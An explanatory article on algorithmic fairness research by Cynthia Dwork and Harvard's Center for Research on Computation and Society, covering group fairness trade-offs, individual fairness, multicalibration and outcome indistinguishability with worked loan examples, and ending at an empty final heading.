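# Algorithmic fairness research by Cynthia Dwork and at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society

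## The Harvard centre, Cynthia Dwork and the problem of fair algorithms

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science concerned with programs that score or sort people, such as applicants for loans, jobs or medical help. Researchers in the field study when the results are unjust and what to do about it. Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS), which ran from 2005 to 2025, brought together several of these researchers. The best known is Cynthia Dwork, a theoretical computer scientist whose 2012 paper with four colleagues began the formal study of fair classification.

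Dwork and researchers at the centre have worked on three areas of algorithmic fairness. The first is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each decision. The second covers multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, which are standards that predictions must meet for many groups at once. The third is fair allocation in public health programmes that lack the resources to help everyone.

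### The centre

CRCS was part of Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). It brought computer scientists together to work with economists, psychologists, legal scholars and ethicists. On its *2019 Research* page, CRCS said it aimed to create new technology with society's constraints in mind, not only to study the effects of existing technology.

Fairness was one of many topics studied at the centre. Milind Tambe, its last director, listed the others in his farewell letter of May 2025: security and privacy, accessibility, reproducible data analysis, healthcare IT, economic fair division, public health and conservation. For 2020–21 the centre prioritised conservation and public health. Some of its fellows worked directly on fairness. Pragya Sur studied how definitions of fairness based on a measure of similarity relate to those from causal inference, Shahin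 Jabbari worked on the ethics of algorithmic decisions in public health, and Berk Ustun worked on fairness in medicine and consumer finance.

Stuart Shieber, Greg Morrisett, Salil Vadhan, Margo Seltzer and Jim Waldo directed the centre before Tambe. In *CRCS closes after 20 years*, Tambe wrote that the school's leadership decided to close it at the end of the 2024–25 academic year after reviewing the "financial challenges and uncertainties" facing SEAS and the university. He gave no figures and no other reason.

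### Dwork, from privacy to fairness

Dwork came to fairness from cryptography and privacy. She worked at IBM's Almaden laboratory, joined Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley in 2001 and moved to Harvard in January 2017, according to Harvard SEAS's *Leading Silicon Valley computer scientist to join Harvard faculty* (2016). The school's dean said at the time that her work would fit well with CRCS, and the centre later listed her among its people.

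Her most widely used invention is differential privacy, which she developed with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith in 2006. An analysis is differentially private if its results would look almost the same whether or not any one person's data went into it. Analysts usually achieve this by adding a little random noise, so that a published statistic reveals very little about any individual.

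The US Census Bureau used the method for publications based on the 2020 census. On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce forbade the bureau to add noise to its statistics and restricted it mainly to rounding, grouping and ranges. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that many colleagues cosigned, argued that the order would make the statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. One of the post's examples is a county with two breweries. If the bureau publishes the total number of brewery workers, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the competitor employs.

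Fairness requires a different guarantee from privacy, since a lender can keep everyone's data secret and still treat applicants unfairly. Dwork has described algorithms as "literally and inexorably, a codification of values", and in her fairness research she tries to define some of those values precisely enough to prove things about them.

"CRCS research" on fairness is a loose name for work by many people, some of it done before they came to Harvard and some of it done elsewhere. Dwork wrote the 2012 paper on individual fairness while at Microsoft Research. Her coauthors, according to Harvard University's *Cynthia Dwork* profile, were Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. Four researchers at Stanford University and the Weizmann Institute in Israel (Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Reingold and Guy Rothblum) developed multicalibration without Dwork. She later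 took it up, and in 2020 the Sloan Foundation (2020), a research funder, gave Harvard $995,133 for a project of hers that built on it. While at Harvard, she also developed outcome indistinguishability with Kim, Reingold and others. Tambe's group did the allocation research with Google and other partners, using restless bandits, a model of a planner who can help only a few people each round.

### Fairness between groups, in one example

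Much of this work responds to the weaknesses of simpler definitions of fairness, which compare groups. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants in group A and 100 in group B. The groups differ in a trait such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination, so researchers call them protected groups.

The bank has a *predictor*, a rule that gives each person a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability of an outcome (here, that the person would repay). This predictor is crude and produces only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The bank also has a *classifier*, a rule, possibly randomized, that assigns each person a decision. Under this classifier, the bank lends to everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2.

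| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, loan | 50 people, 40 would repay | 20 people, 16 would repay |
| Score 0.2, refusal | 50 people, 10 would repay | 80 people, 16 would repay |
| All who would repay | 50 | 32 |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Loans among those who would default | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

*Calibration* means that among people with a score of v, a fraction of about v have the outcome. The bank's scores are calibrated in both groups. In each group, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 would repay, as would 20% of those with a score of 0.2, so a loan officer can read a score the same way for everybody.

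*Statistical parity* means that each group receives each decision at the same rate. The bank does not meet this standard, because it lends to 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

*Error-rate balance* means that the classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The bank fails this test too, because a person in group B who would repay has a 50% chance of being refused, compared with 20% for such a person in group A. Someone in group B could reasonably call that unfair, and the bank could as reasonably reply that its scores mean what they are supposed to mean.

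A better predictor would shrink the gap, but it would almost never close it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that calibration within groups and balanced errors can hold together only in two special cases: the groups have the same repayment rate, or the predictor is perfect. Their version of balance applies to the scores themselves. It requires that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default do too. (In the example, the averages for people who would repay are 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.)

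Let p be the share of a group that would repay, x the average score of those people, and y the average score of the rest. The group's average score is then px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this average to equal p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the predictor is never wrong. If a calibrated predictor is imperfect, the group's overall repayment rate must affect individual scores, and people in the lower-rate group who would repay get lower scores as a result.

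The bank could keep its calibrated scores and balance the errors of its *decisions*, but only by treating the same score differently in the two groups. With these numbers, it could reject about a third of the people in group A who scored 0.8, chosen by lottery, and lend to about 8% of the people in group B who scored 0.2. The bank would then refuse 46% of good borrowers in each group, which is far worse than before for group A and barely better for group B.

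Dwork regards group measures as a poor basis for judging fairness. In a lecture at Northeastern University, she objected that statistical parity does not necessarily lead to equity and that the boundaries of groups are hard to define (George, *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*). On the first point, the bank could reach parity by lending to 30 more people in group B, regardless of which of them could repay.

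### Fairness as a part of trustworthy AI

Governments now ask for fair AI as part of trustworthy AI, and they leave the choice between these definitions open. In the United States the main document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency. NIST lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy systems, alongside safety, reliability, transparency and privacy. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the guide. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so it is unclear how much of the fairness language will remain.

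The European Union's binding AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. The requirement does not specify which statistic to use, so two banks could both say they had looked for bias, one by checking calibration and the other by checking error rates, and reach opposite conclusions about the same predictor.

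The duty also does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will not apply to a private lender's system already in service by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The rules were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for technical standards on how companies can comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

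Somebody therefore has to decide what fairness will mean in each case, and at present that is usually whoever builds or buys the system. Dwork and the Harvard legal scholar Martha Minow treat this as one source of public distrust in their essay *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Consumers, criminal defendants and parents have few if any ways to question the algorithms that affect them, and no part in designing them. Dwork and Minow want a wider range of people to help decide what an algorithm is for, which data it learns from and how its makers judge it. They also report an experiment in which people who could give feedback to a system came to trust it less, perhaps because they saw more of its mistakes. This result counts against participation as a way to win trust, but hardly as a way to find mistakes.

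Dwork's position goes beyond choosing a measure. In the Northeastern lecture, her answer to developers who say that a sexist scoring function is the best they can do with their data was "Then don't produce the scoring function." She would have them look for different data. She also hopes to build predictors that estimate people's chances in a fairer world than the one the data came from. Who decides would then matter even more, because someone has to describe that fairer world.

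It is also hard to check whether an algorithm meets a definition of fairness. The table above shows how many of the people refused loans would have repaid them, which no real bank would know. Dwork and Minow make the more general point that there is no ground truth against which to check a prediction about someone new. When an algorithm scores a student's chance of graduating within four years, the outcome is still undetermined, and it is not obvious what the "probability" of a one-time event means. Dwork and Minow expect little from publishing the code, since the features that a learning algorithm constructs rarely make sense even to experts. They put more weight on audits by independent experts with access to critical information. Dwork, Kim, Reingold and others had already studied the technical question of how much access an auditor needs in their 2021 paper on outcome indistinguishability.

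European law partly addresses this problem. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the documentation that the Act requires, through the authorities that supervise the market. But companies often need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to test for bias, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act lets companies process them for this purpose where strictly necessary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the job, the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards, and no other party may have access to them. The last condition protects the people in the data, but it also seems to prevent outside auditors from relying on this permission. Companies that only use a high-risk system, and those whose AI is outside the high-risk class, have the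 permission but no obligation to look for bias.

A predictor can satisfy every statistical test of fairness and still not benefit the people it scores. Dwork and Minow draw on the political theorist Russell Hardin's idea that people trust someone when they have reason to think that person's interests include their own. People affected by an algorithm often have no such reason, because a company or government agency ordered it for its own purposes. Their clearest example is a tool meant to identify detainees who would need extra support after release, which officials then used to decide whom to release. A high score that was meant to bring someone help could now keep them in jail. Measuring calibration, parity and error rates would not reveal this change, since the scores could be identical in both uses.

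Dwork and Minow ask for ways to appeal and correct errors, with spending on them in proportion to the harm the errors can do. They say that designers who object that this would cost too much at their scale "are scaling irresponsibly".

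## Treating similar people similarly: individual fairness

People who appeal a decision often point to someone much like themselves who got a better one. Individual fairness turns that complaint into a mathematical requirement that similar people have similar chances. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which is usually dated 2012 because it appeared at a conference that year.

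Dwork and colleagues started partly from a newspaper report about a credit card company that used an online tracking network to decide which cards to show website visitors first. The network sorted visitors into 66 groups. Such a system could steer members of a minority towards worse offers. The researchers looked for a guarantee of fairness that would not depend on the company's good faith, but would leave it free to pursue its own interests within those limits.

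### Why equal rates are not enough

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways in which statistical parity between groups can hold while individuals still have good reason to complain.

Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. An employer who wants talent and selects for economics can hire at equal rates from both groups and still choose the wrong people from the minority. Dwork and colleagues call this *reduced utility*. In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, and their poor results later serve as an excuse for rejecting others. A careless employer who picks members of the minority at random can do the same damage. In *subset targeting*, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks likely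 customers in one and people with no interest in the other.

These cases are mostly hypothetical, so they show that parity permits abuse but not how often it happens.

In the engineering example, the employer goes wrong by ignoring group membership. Dwork and colleagues use the term "fairness through blindness" for deleting attributes such as sex and race from an algorithm's data, which is many people's first idea of how to make it fair. They argue that this also fails to hide the deleted information, because other data can reveal it. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, likewise lets a bank exclude people of colour without recording anyone's race. Their alternative, the "awareness" in the paper's title, is a judgement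 about who is similar to whom, which may take group membership into account.

### The condition

A *similarity metric* d expresses that judgement. For each pair of people x and y, d(x, y) is a number from 0 (alike for this task) to 1 (as different as possible). The classifier M gives each person a set of chances, M(x), one for each possible decision. Individual fairness requires, for every pair,

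D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output can't change faster than the input. The simplest choice for D is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the chances. For a yes-or-no decision, it is just the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One has a poorer family, but the metric ignores this and puts the applicants at a distance of 0.01. An algorithm that learned from past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times the 0.01 that the condition allows.

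Decisions have to be random because a certain yes and a certain no are at distance 1. Without randomness, a lender could treat two people differently only if the metric placed them at the maximum distance. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that if applicants vary continuously, with no gaps between one kind and the next, the only non-random rules that satisfy the condition treat everyone the same. Randomness lets the probability of a yes change gradually as applicants become less alike.

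Some people find lotteries inherently unfair, and Dwork has examined this intuition with a thought experiment, recounted in Cerbone's *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021). A court has ten cases and five prison beds. Choosing five of the ten at random for prison seems unacceptable. Yet people accept it if the court hears the cases in random order and releases the last five because the prison is full, even though the odds are the same.

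### The best rule a lender can choose

Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among them by stating a loss for each decision about each person. A computer then finds the chances that minimize the average loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in the chances, so this is a linear program, a type of problem computers solve efficiently.

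A lender has three applicants, with d(A, B) = 0.2, d(B, C) = 0.3 and d(A, C) = 0.5. It wants to lend to A but not to C, and is indifferent about B. It loses 1 if it refuses A and 1 if it lends to C, so its expected total loss is (1 − A's chance of a loan) + C's chance of a loan.

| Rule | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | Expected loss | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's ideal | 1 | any | 0 | 0 | No |
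| Lend to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A best fair rule | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Another best fair rule | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The loss equals 1 minus the gap between A's and C's chances, and that gap can't exceed 0.5, so no fair rule can bring the loss below 0.5. B's chance doesn't affect the loss, but it must still satisfy the fairness constraint: with A at 1 and C at 0.5, only 0.8 is close enough to both. If lending to C added 2 to the loss instead of 1, the lender would prefer the last rule. The metric limits how differently the lender can treat people but doesn't determine how generous the lender must be.

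Differential privacy, Dwork's earlier guarantee that one person's data barely affect a published result, is a special case of the condition, with databases in place of people and published results in place of decisions. The distance d between two databases is a small number ε times the number of records in which they differ. D now compares probabilities by their ratio, so the condition requires that no result be more than e^d times as likely with one database as with the other. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

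The link let Dwork and colleagues borrow a privacy technique that is faster than the linear program. They also proved that some loss is unavoidable under this version of fairness. Roughly, the more independent ways people can differ, the greater the loss any fair rule can be forced to incur.

### When similar treatment leads to equal rates

Individual fairness sometimes produces statistical parity on its own, depending on the *earthmover distance* between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the types of people it contains, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work here means the amount of earth moved times how far it moves under the metric.

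Suppose there are two types of applicant, type 0 and type 1, at a distance of 0.5 from each other. One group is 90% type 0, and the other is 10% type 0. Making the first group's mix match the second's means moving 80% of the group a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dwork and colleagues proved that this number is the largest possible gap in approval rates under any individually fair rule, provided that D is total variation and no distance exceeds 1. A lender can reach this gap by approving everyone of type 1 and half of type 0, which gives the first group an approval rate of 55% and the second 95%. If both groups had the same mix of types, the earthmover distance would be 0, and their approval rates would be equal under every individually fair rule.

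When the groups are far apart, the condition offers a minority little protection. In the paper's example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could drive away most of the minority and few others by showing an offensive ad to everyone with a low score. The condition would allow this because the metric puts low and high scorers far apart. Requiring parity as well as individual fairness is too strict, because almost everybody must then get the same treatment.

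Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise they call "fair affirmative action". They first match each minority member with a lottery over majority members, keeping the matches as close as possible while spreading the minority evenly over the whole majority. The linear program then sets chances for the majority alone, and each minority member receives the average of their matches' chances. This guarantees parity, up to a small chosen error, and similar treatment within each group but not between groups. A majority applicant may therefore have a noticeably lower chance than a similar minority applicant. The average size of such violations is at most the average distance between minority members and their matches.

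Alternatively, one could change the metric, on the view that test scores understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities. In Fleisher's example, a university counts a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Treating the two alike then satisfies the condition, but whether a decision counts as fair depends on who sets the metric.

### Where the metric comes from

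Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to a metric is "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They propose that a regulator impose a metric or a civil rights organisation suggest one, and that it stay public and open to revision. They observe that lenders and colleges already use metrics of a kind, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and they want these made public. Publication would at least let people see what they disagree about. But the proposal assumes that some institution has the knowledge and authority to settle these disagreements, and existing scores may carry past discrimination into the new metric.

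In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), Christina Ilvento, then at Harvard, tried to obtain the metric from a "fairness arbiter", a person who can recognise similarity without being able to define it. Asking the arbiter for a numerical distance for every pair would be impractical, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. Ilvento's method relies mostly on the easier question of which of two people is more like a third. It uses the answers to rank everyone else by distance from one reference person, which takes roughly 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 people. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for only a few places in the ranking.

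If Ann is 0.2 from the reference person and Bob is 0.5, they must be at least 0.3 apart. They may be further apart, but an underestimate is safe, because a classifier that obeys the smaller distance also obeys the true one. The drawback is that two people at the same distance from the reference person look identical, so the lender must treat them alike even if they differ a great deal. Adding more reference people reduces the problem.

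Ilvento assumes an arbiter who is knowledgeable, consistent and free of explicit bias, or several who agree on everything. A relaxed version tolerates small errors and answers of "too close to call". Extending the metric to new people also requires assuming that a computer can learn to tell who lies within a given distance of a reference person. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses the same kind of question and treats the answers as partly random, but it assumes that the metric is a weighted distance between people's recorded features.

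Fleisher's objection to arbiters still applies despite these refinements. Random mistakes cancel out over many answers, but a prejudice that most arbiters share, perhaps without knowing it, does not. Fleisher suggests also checking the resulting decisions against group statistics, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) weaken the guarantee so that nobody needs the whole metric. Experts score a random sample of pairs of people, and their scores need only be right on average. The classifier must satisfy the condition on average within each of many sets of pairs, instead of for every pair. The sets can overlap, and there can be very many of them because the sample needed grows only with the logarithm of their number.

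An average can hide bad treatment, so the choice of sets matters. If the only set compared all white applicants with all Black applicants, and the two groups had very different credit scores overall, a lender could still favour unqualified white applicants over qualified Black ones. Kim and colleagues therefore include every set that a simple enough computation can identify, an idea that also underlies multicalibration. When a set contains mostly similar pairs, its guarantee is close to the individual one. For example, if the average distance in a set is 0.01 and the permitted error is 0.01, then for at least 80% of its pairs the gap in treatment exceeds their distance by no more than 0.1. The method assumes that each set is large enough to appear in the sample, so a person with an unusual combination of traits may get no protection.

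An algorithm can also enforce individual fairness without measuring distances between people. In *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, judges or affected people choose pairs who should receive similar treatment, and an algorithm minimizes errors subject to those choices, which need not fit any metric. The algorithm enforces the choosers' view of fairness, which is not necessarily correct.

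### Fair parts, unfair whole

Even a good metric for each decision would not guarantee fairness when decisions interact. Dwork and Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that, for essentially any two tasks that compete for the same people, some classifiers that are fair separately are unfair when used together, whatever rule settles the competition.

Online advertising is their main example. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for the job ad is 0, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, which is fair if they differ enough as shoppers. The page has room for one ad, and the seller always outbids the employer when both bid. The first person therefore sees the job ad with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second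 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though each advertiser meets the condition for its own task.

Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing the advertiser first, by a lottery with the same odds for everyone, and then running that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, each person has a 0.25 chance of seeing the job ad. This method leaves more of the website's ad space empty. In the example, the expected number of ads shown to the two people falls from 1.5 to 1.

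Group statistics can make the problem harder to see. If sellers of household goods compete hardest for new mothers, an employer who notices that too few women see its job ad may bid more for all women. The ad then reaches more women without children, so the totals for men and women match, but mothers still miss it. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent. An auditor who tests each advertiser separately would find nothing wrong, so the audit has to cover the whole system.

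### Is similar treatment the same as fairness?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness is a useful tool but not a definition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court whose software raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Fleisher thinks the people affected could rightly call this unfair. Ben-David and colleagues disagree, holding that a decision about one person can be mistaken but is unfair only in comparison with how others fare. The disagreement is partly about what "unfair" means. On either view, individual fairness does not protect people from equally bad treatment, so a separate accuracy requirement is needed.

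A deeper objection is that the definition is circular. Fleisher compares two universities whose admissions algorithms both take race into account. One algorithm has learned to favour white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal opportunities. Each university can produce a metric under which its algorithm treats similar people similarly, so telling the two apart requires a prior moral judgement about which differences should count. Dwork and colleagues largely accept this, since they ask society to supply the metric. Once people have agreed on the distances, the condition applies them consistently to every pair, which is useful but less than a definition of fairness. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness in scoring can itself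 be manipulated, and argues that it demands very little under some choices of features and metric.

Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric always exists. Two applicants have the same grades and test scores, but one has done charity work and the other has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. The science competitor then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If distance from an ideal applicant must reflect these judgements, the volunteer must be exactly as far from the ideal as the science competitor is both before and after her score rises. No metric can satisfy this, because the higher score brings the science competitor closer to the ideal.

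The argument depends on reading distance as a ranking of merit, but the fairness condition uses distance only to limit gaps in treatment. Ilvento also shows that underestimating distance is safe. A regulator could therefore place the volunteer very close to the scientist, with either score, without deciding who is better. The committee would lose some freedom to distinguish between them, which seems tolerable when it can't say which it prefers.

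Philosophers also dispute whether individual and group fairness conflict. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who then misses an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about the case, not from rival principles. If discrimination has made the women's records look weaker than their abilities, a metric that corrects for it would weaken the man's complaint, which is stronger if the records are accurate. Binns also notes that individual fairness, despite its name, does not mean judging each person individually, because the model still generalises from recorded features and gives anyone with the same features the same chances.

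Ben-David and colleagues argue that individual fairness is distinctive because a small, finite set of people is enough to prove a violation. For Dwork's condition, two are enough. This suits appeals and lawsuits better than a group statistic does, but Ben-David and colleagues would add a rule for determining which of the two was harmed, since the original condition shows only that their treatment differed. In practice, random decisions also make violations harder to prove. Two people with equal chances of approval may get different outcomes, so a complainant needs to know the chances themselves.

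### Language models

Recent work applies the idea to language models, whose output is often text rather than a yes or no. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) puts the similarity condition into the prompt as a constraint on the model's answers. An instruction is a much weaker constraint than those in a linear program, whose solutions must satisfy them.

Other researchers test models from the outside. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that compares a model's responses to paired prompts that differ in a sensitive attribute. It reports a "fairness bug" when the responses differ too much in meaning. Judging whether two responses are similar is harder than judging whether two prompts are. The researchers compared three measures of similarity in meaning and chose the one that found bugs most consistently at a threshold of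 0.9. This criterion favours a sensitive measure, which could also flag harmless differences in wording.

Some differences between answers are desirable. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests whether a model responds differently to library users from different groups, then examines whether the differences are justified. A more formal reply can be good service if it responds to a user's institutional role, but it would be bias if it responded to the user's race or sex. The researchers must decide which differences are appropriate, as a regulator would for loans.

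## Accurate predictions for every identifiable group: multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a lender's predictor gives the same score, 0.3, to 1,000 borrowers, and 300 of them repay. The score is calibrated, because it matches the repayment rate of the people who received it. But 200 of the borrowers belong to a subgroup that the lender could recognise from its own records, and 140 of them repay, a rate of 0.7. Among the other 800, only 160 repay, a rate of 0.2. The score is too low for the subgroup and too high for everyone else, and the errors cancel out. If the lender approves only people who score above 0.5, it rejects the whole subgroup, although most of its members would have repaid.

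In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) considered a lender whose learning algorithm concentrates on the most profitable customers and gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. That score can be calibrated for the community as a whole even though its creditworthy members get no loans. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to rule this out.

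A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every score v, the people in S who receive score v have the outcome at a rate within α of v. The small number α is the permitted error. The definition also allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group, so that very rare scores don't matter. The groups can overlap, and they need not correspond to race, sex or any other protected trait. For example, the collection might contain every group defined by the values of four recorded attributes. With 100 yes-or-no attributes to choose from, that makes about 63 million groups.

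Multicalibration covers only groups that a simple computation can identify because, after the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find some set of people who did better than their scores. If the lender could have identified these people beforehand from its data, the predictor should have given them higher scores. Otherwise, they may just have been lucky, in which case no predictor could have done better.

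*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition that requires only the average score in each group to match the average outcome. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and the predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half 0. The group's average is right, but only half of the people who score 1 repay, so the predictor is not multicalibrated.

### Correcting one group at a time

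The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, though it can also start from an existing predictor. It searches each group for a sizeable set of people with similar scores whose average outcome is too far from those scores, shifts their scores by the difference, and searches again. It stops when it finds no such set.

In the example, the algorithm finds the 200 borrowers who score 0.3 but repay at a rate of 0.7, and raises their scores to 0.7. The 800 borrowers still at 0.3 repay at a rate of 0.2, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.2.

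Since the groups overlap, correcting the scores for one could make them less accurate for another. The process still ends, because every correction reduces the mean squared error, the average squared gap between score and outcome. Correcting an error of size e on a fraction m of the people reduces it by m × e². The first correction above reduces it by 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032 and the second by 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, which together take it from 0.21 to 0.17.

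Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and the error can't fall below zero. If the algorithm corrects only errors of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of people, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0001, so the algorithm can make at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups there are.

That calculation treats the repayment rates as known. In practice the algorithm estimates them from a sample. Because it reuses the same data and its earlier corrections affect which sets it checks next, it risks fitting the quirks of that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with differential privacy. The algorithm submits a guess for each set and receives a noisy estimate only if the guess is clearly off. Because the answers barely depend on any one person in the sample, they also hold for people outside it.

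The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting 63 million groups takes roughly eight times as much data as protecting ten. Computing time is the harder constraint, since the basic algorithm checks every group. A faster search requires a *weak agnostic learner*, a program that finds a rule correlated with a set of labels whenever some group in the collection is noticeably correlated with them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an efficient program for multicalibration yields an efficient weak agnostic learner, and vice versa. Agnostic learning is known to be hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions any method's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. A lender could therefore have enough data to protect every simply described group but not enough computing power.

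Multicalibration reduces accuracy little, if at all, because the corrections themselves reduce error. But it makes the predictor more complex, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out, since each correction adds another rule. Equal error rates, by contrast, can require a predictor to ignore real differences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts the risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. The company should not understate their risk for the sake of balance, nor should it rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences within each population.

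### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Multicalibration is about rates in groups, so it doesn't settle what a prediction of 0.7 means for one patient, who will either survive five years or not. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020, usually cited as 2021), Dwork, Kim and colleagues replace this question with one that can be answered. They use the predictor to simulate an outcome for each person, drawn at random with the predicted probability, and ask whether anyone could tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

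A test A looks at a person and an outcome and answers yes or no. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* if, for every test A in a given class,

|Pr[A says yes to a real outcome] − Pr[A says yes to a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a test checks whether each of the 1,000 borrowers belongs to the subgroup and has repaid. The result is yes for 14% of the real cases (0.2 × 0.7) and 6% of the simulated ones (0.2 × 0.3). The gap is 0.08, so the predictor fails whenever ε is below 0.08.

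The strength of the guarantee depends on what information the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files in which the outcomes are either all real or all simulated, and must work out which.

| Access | What the board sees | Corresponding condition | Predictor size that suffices |
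|---|---|---|---|
| None | Files and outcomes | Multiaccuracy | about s/ε² |
| Samples | Also the predictions for those patients | Multicalibration | about s/ε² |
| Queries | Also the prediction for any other patient it asks about | Stronger than multicalibration | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The whole program | Stronger still | doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

In the table, s is the circuit size of the largest test, and q is the number of queries a test can make. O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε². None of the bounds depends on how complicated the real process is.

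The upper two rows match the older conditions because groups can be turned into tests and tests into groups. The test "Is this person in S, and did they survive?" checks the average for S, which is multiaccuracy. A board that also sees predictions can ask "Is this person in S, is the prediction v, and did they survive?", which checks calibration within S. In the earlier example, everyone in the group has an even chance, but half score 1 and half score 0. A score of 1 accompanies a good outcome in 25% of the real cases and 50% of the simulated ones, so a board that sees the scores can tell real cases from simulated ones.

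Queries make the predictor much larger because each query adds a copy of the current predictor to the next version. Whenever a test can tell real outcomes from simulated ones, the algorithm builds that test into the next version. If the test makes q queries, the size can multiply by q at each step, and there may be about 1/ε² steps. If q is 10 and the hidden constant is 1, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the multiplier from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶. Without queries, the same change makes the bound only four times as large.

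### What auditors need to see

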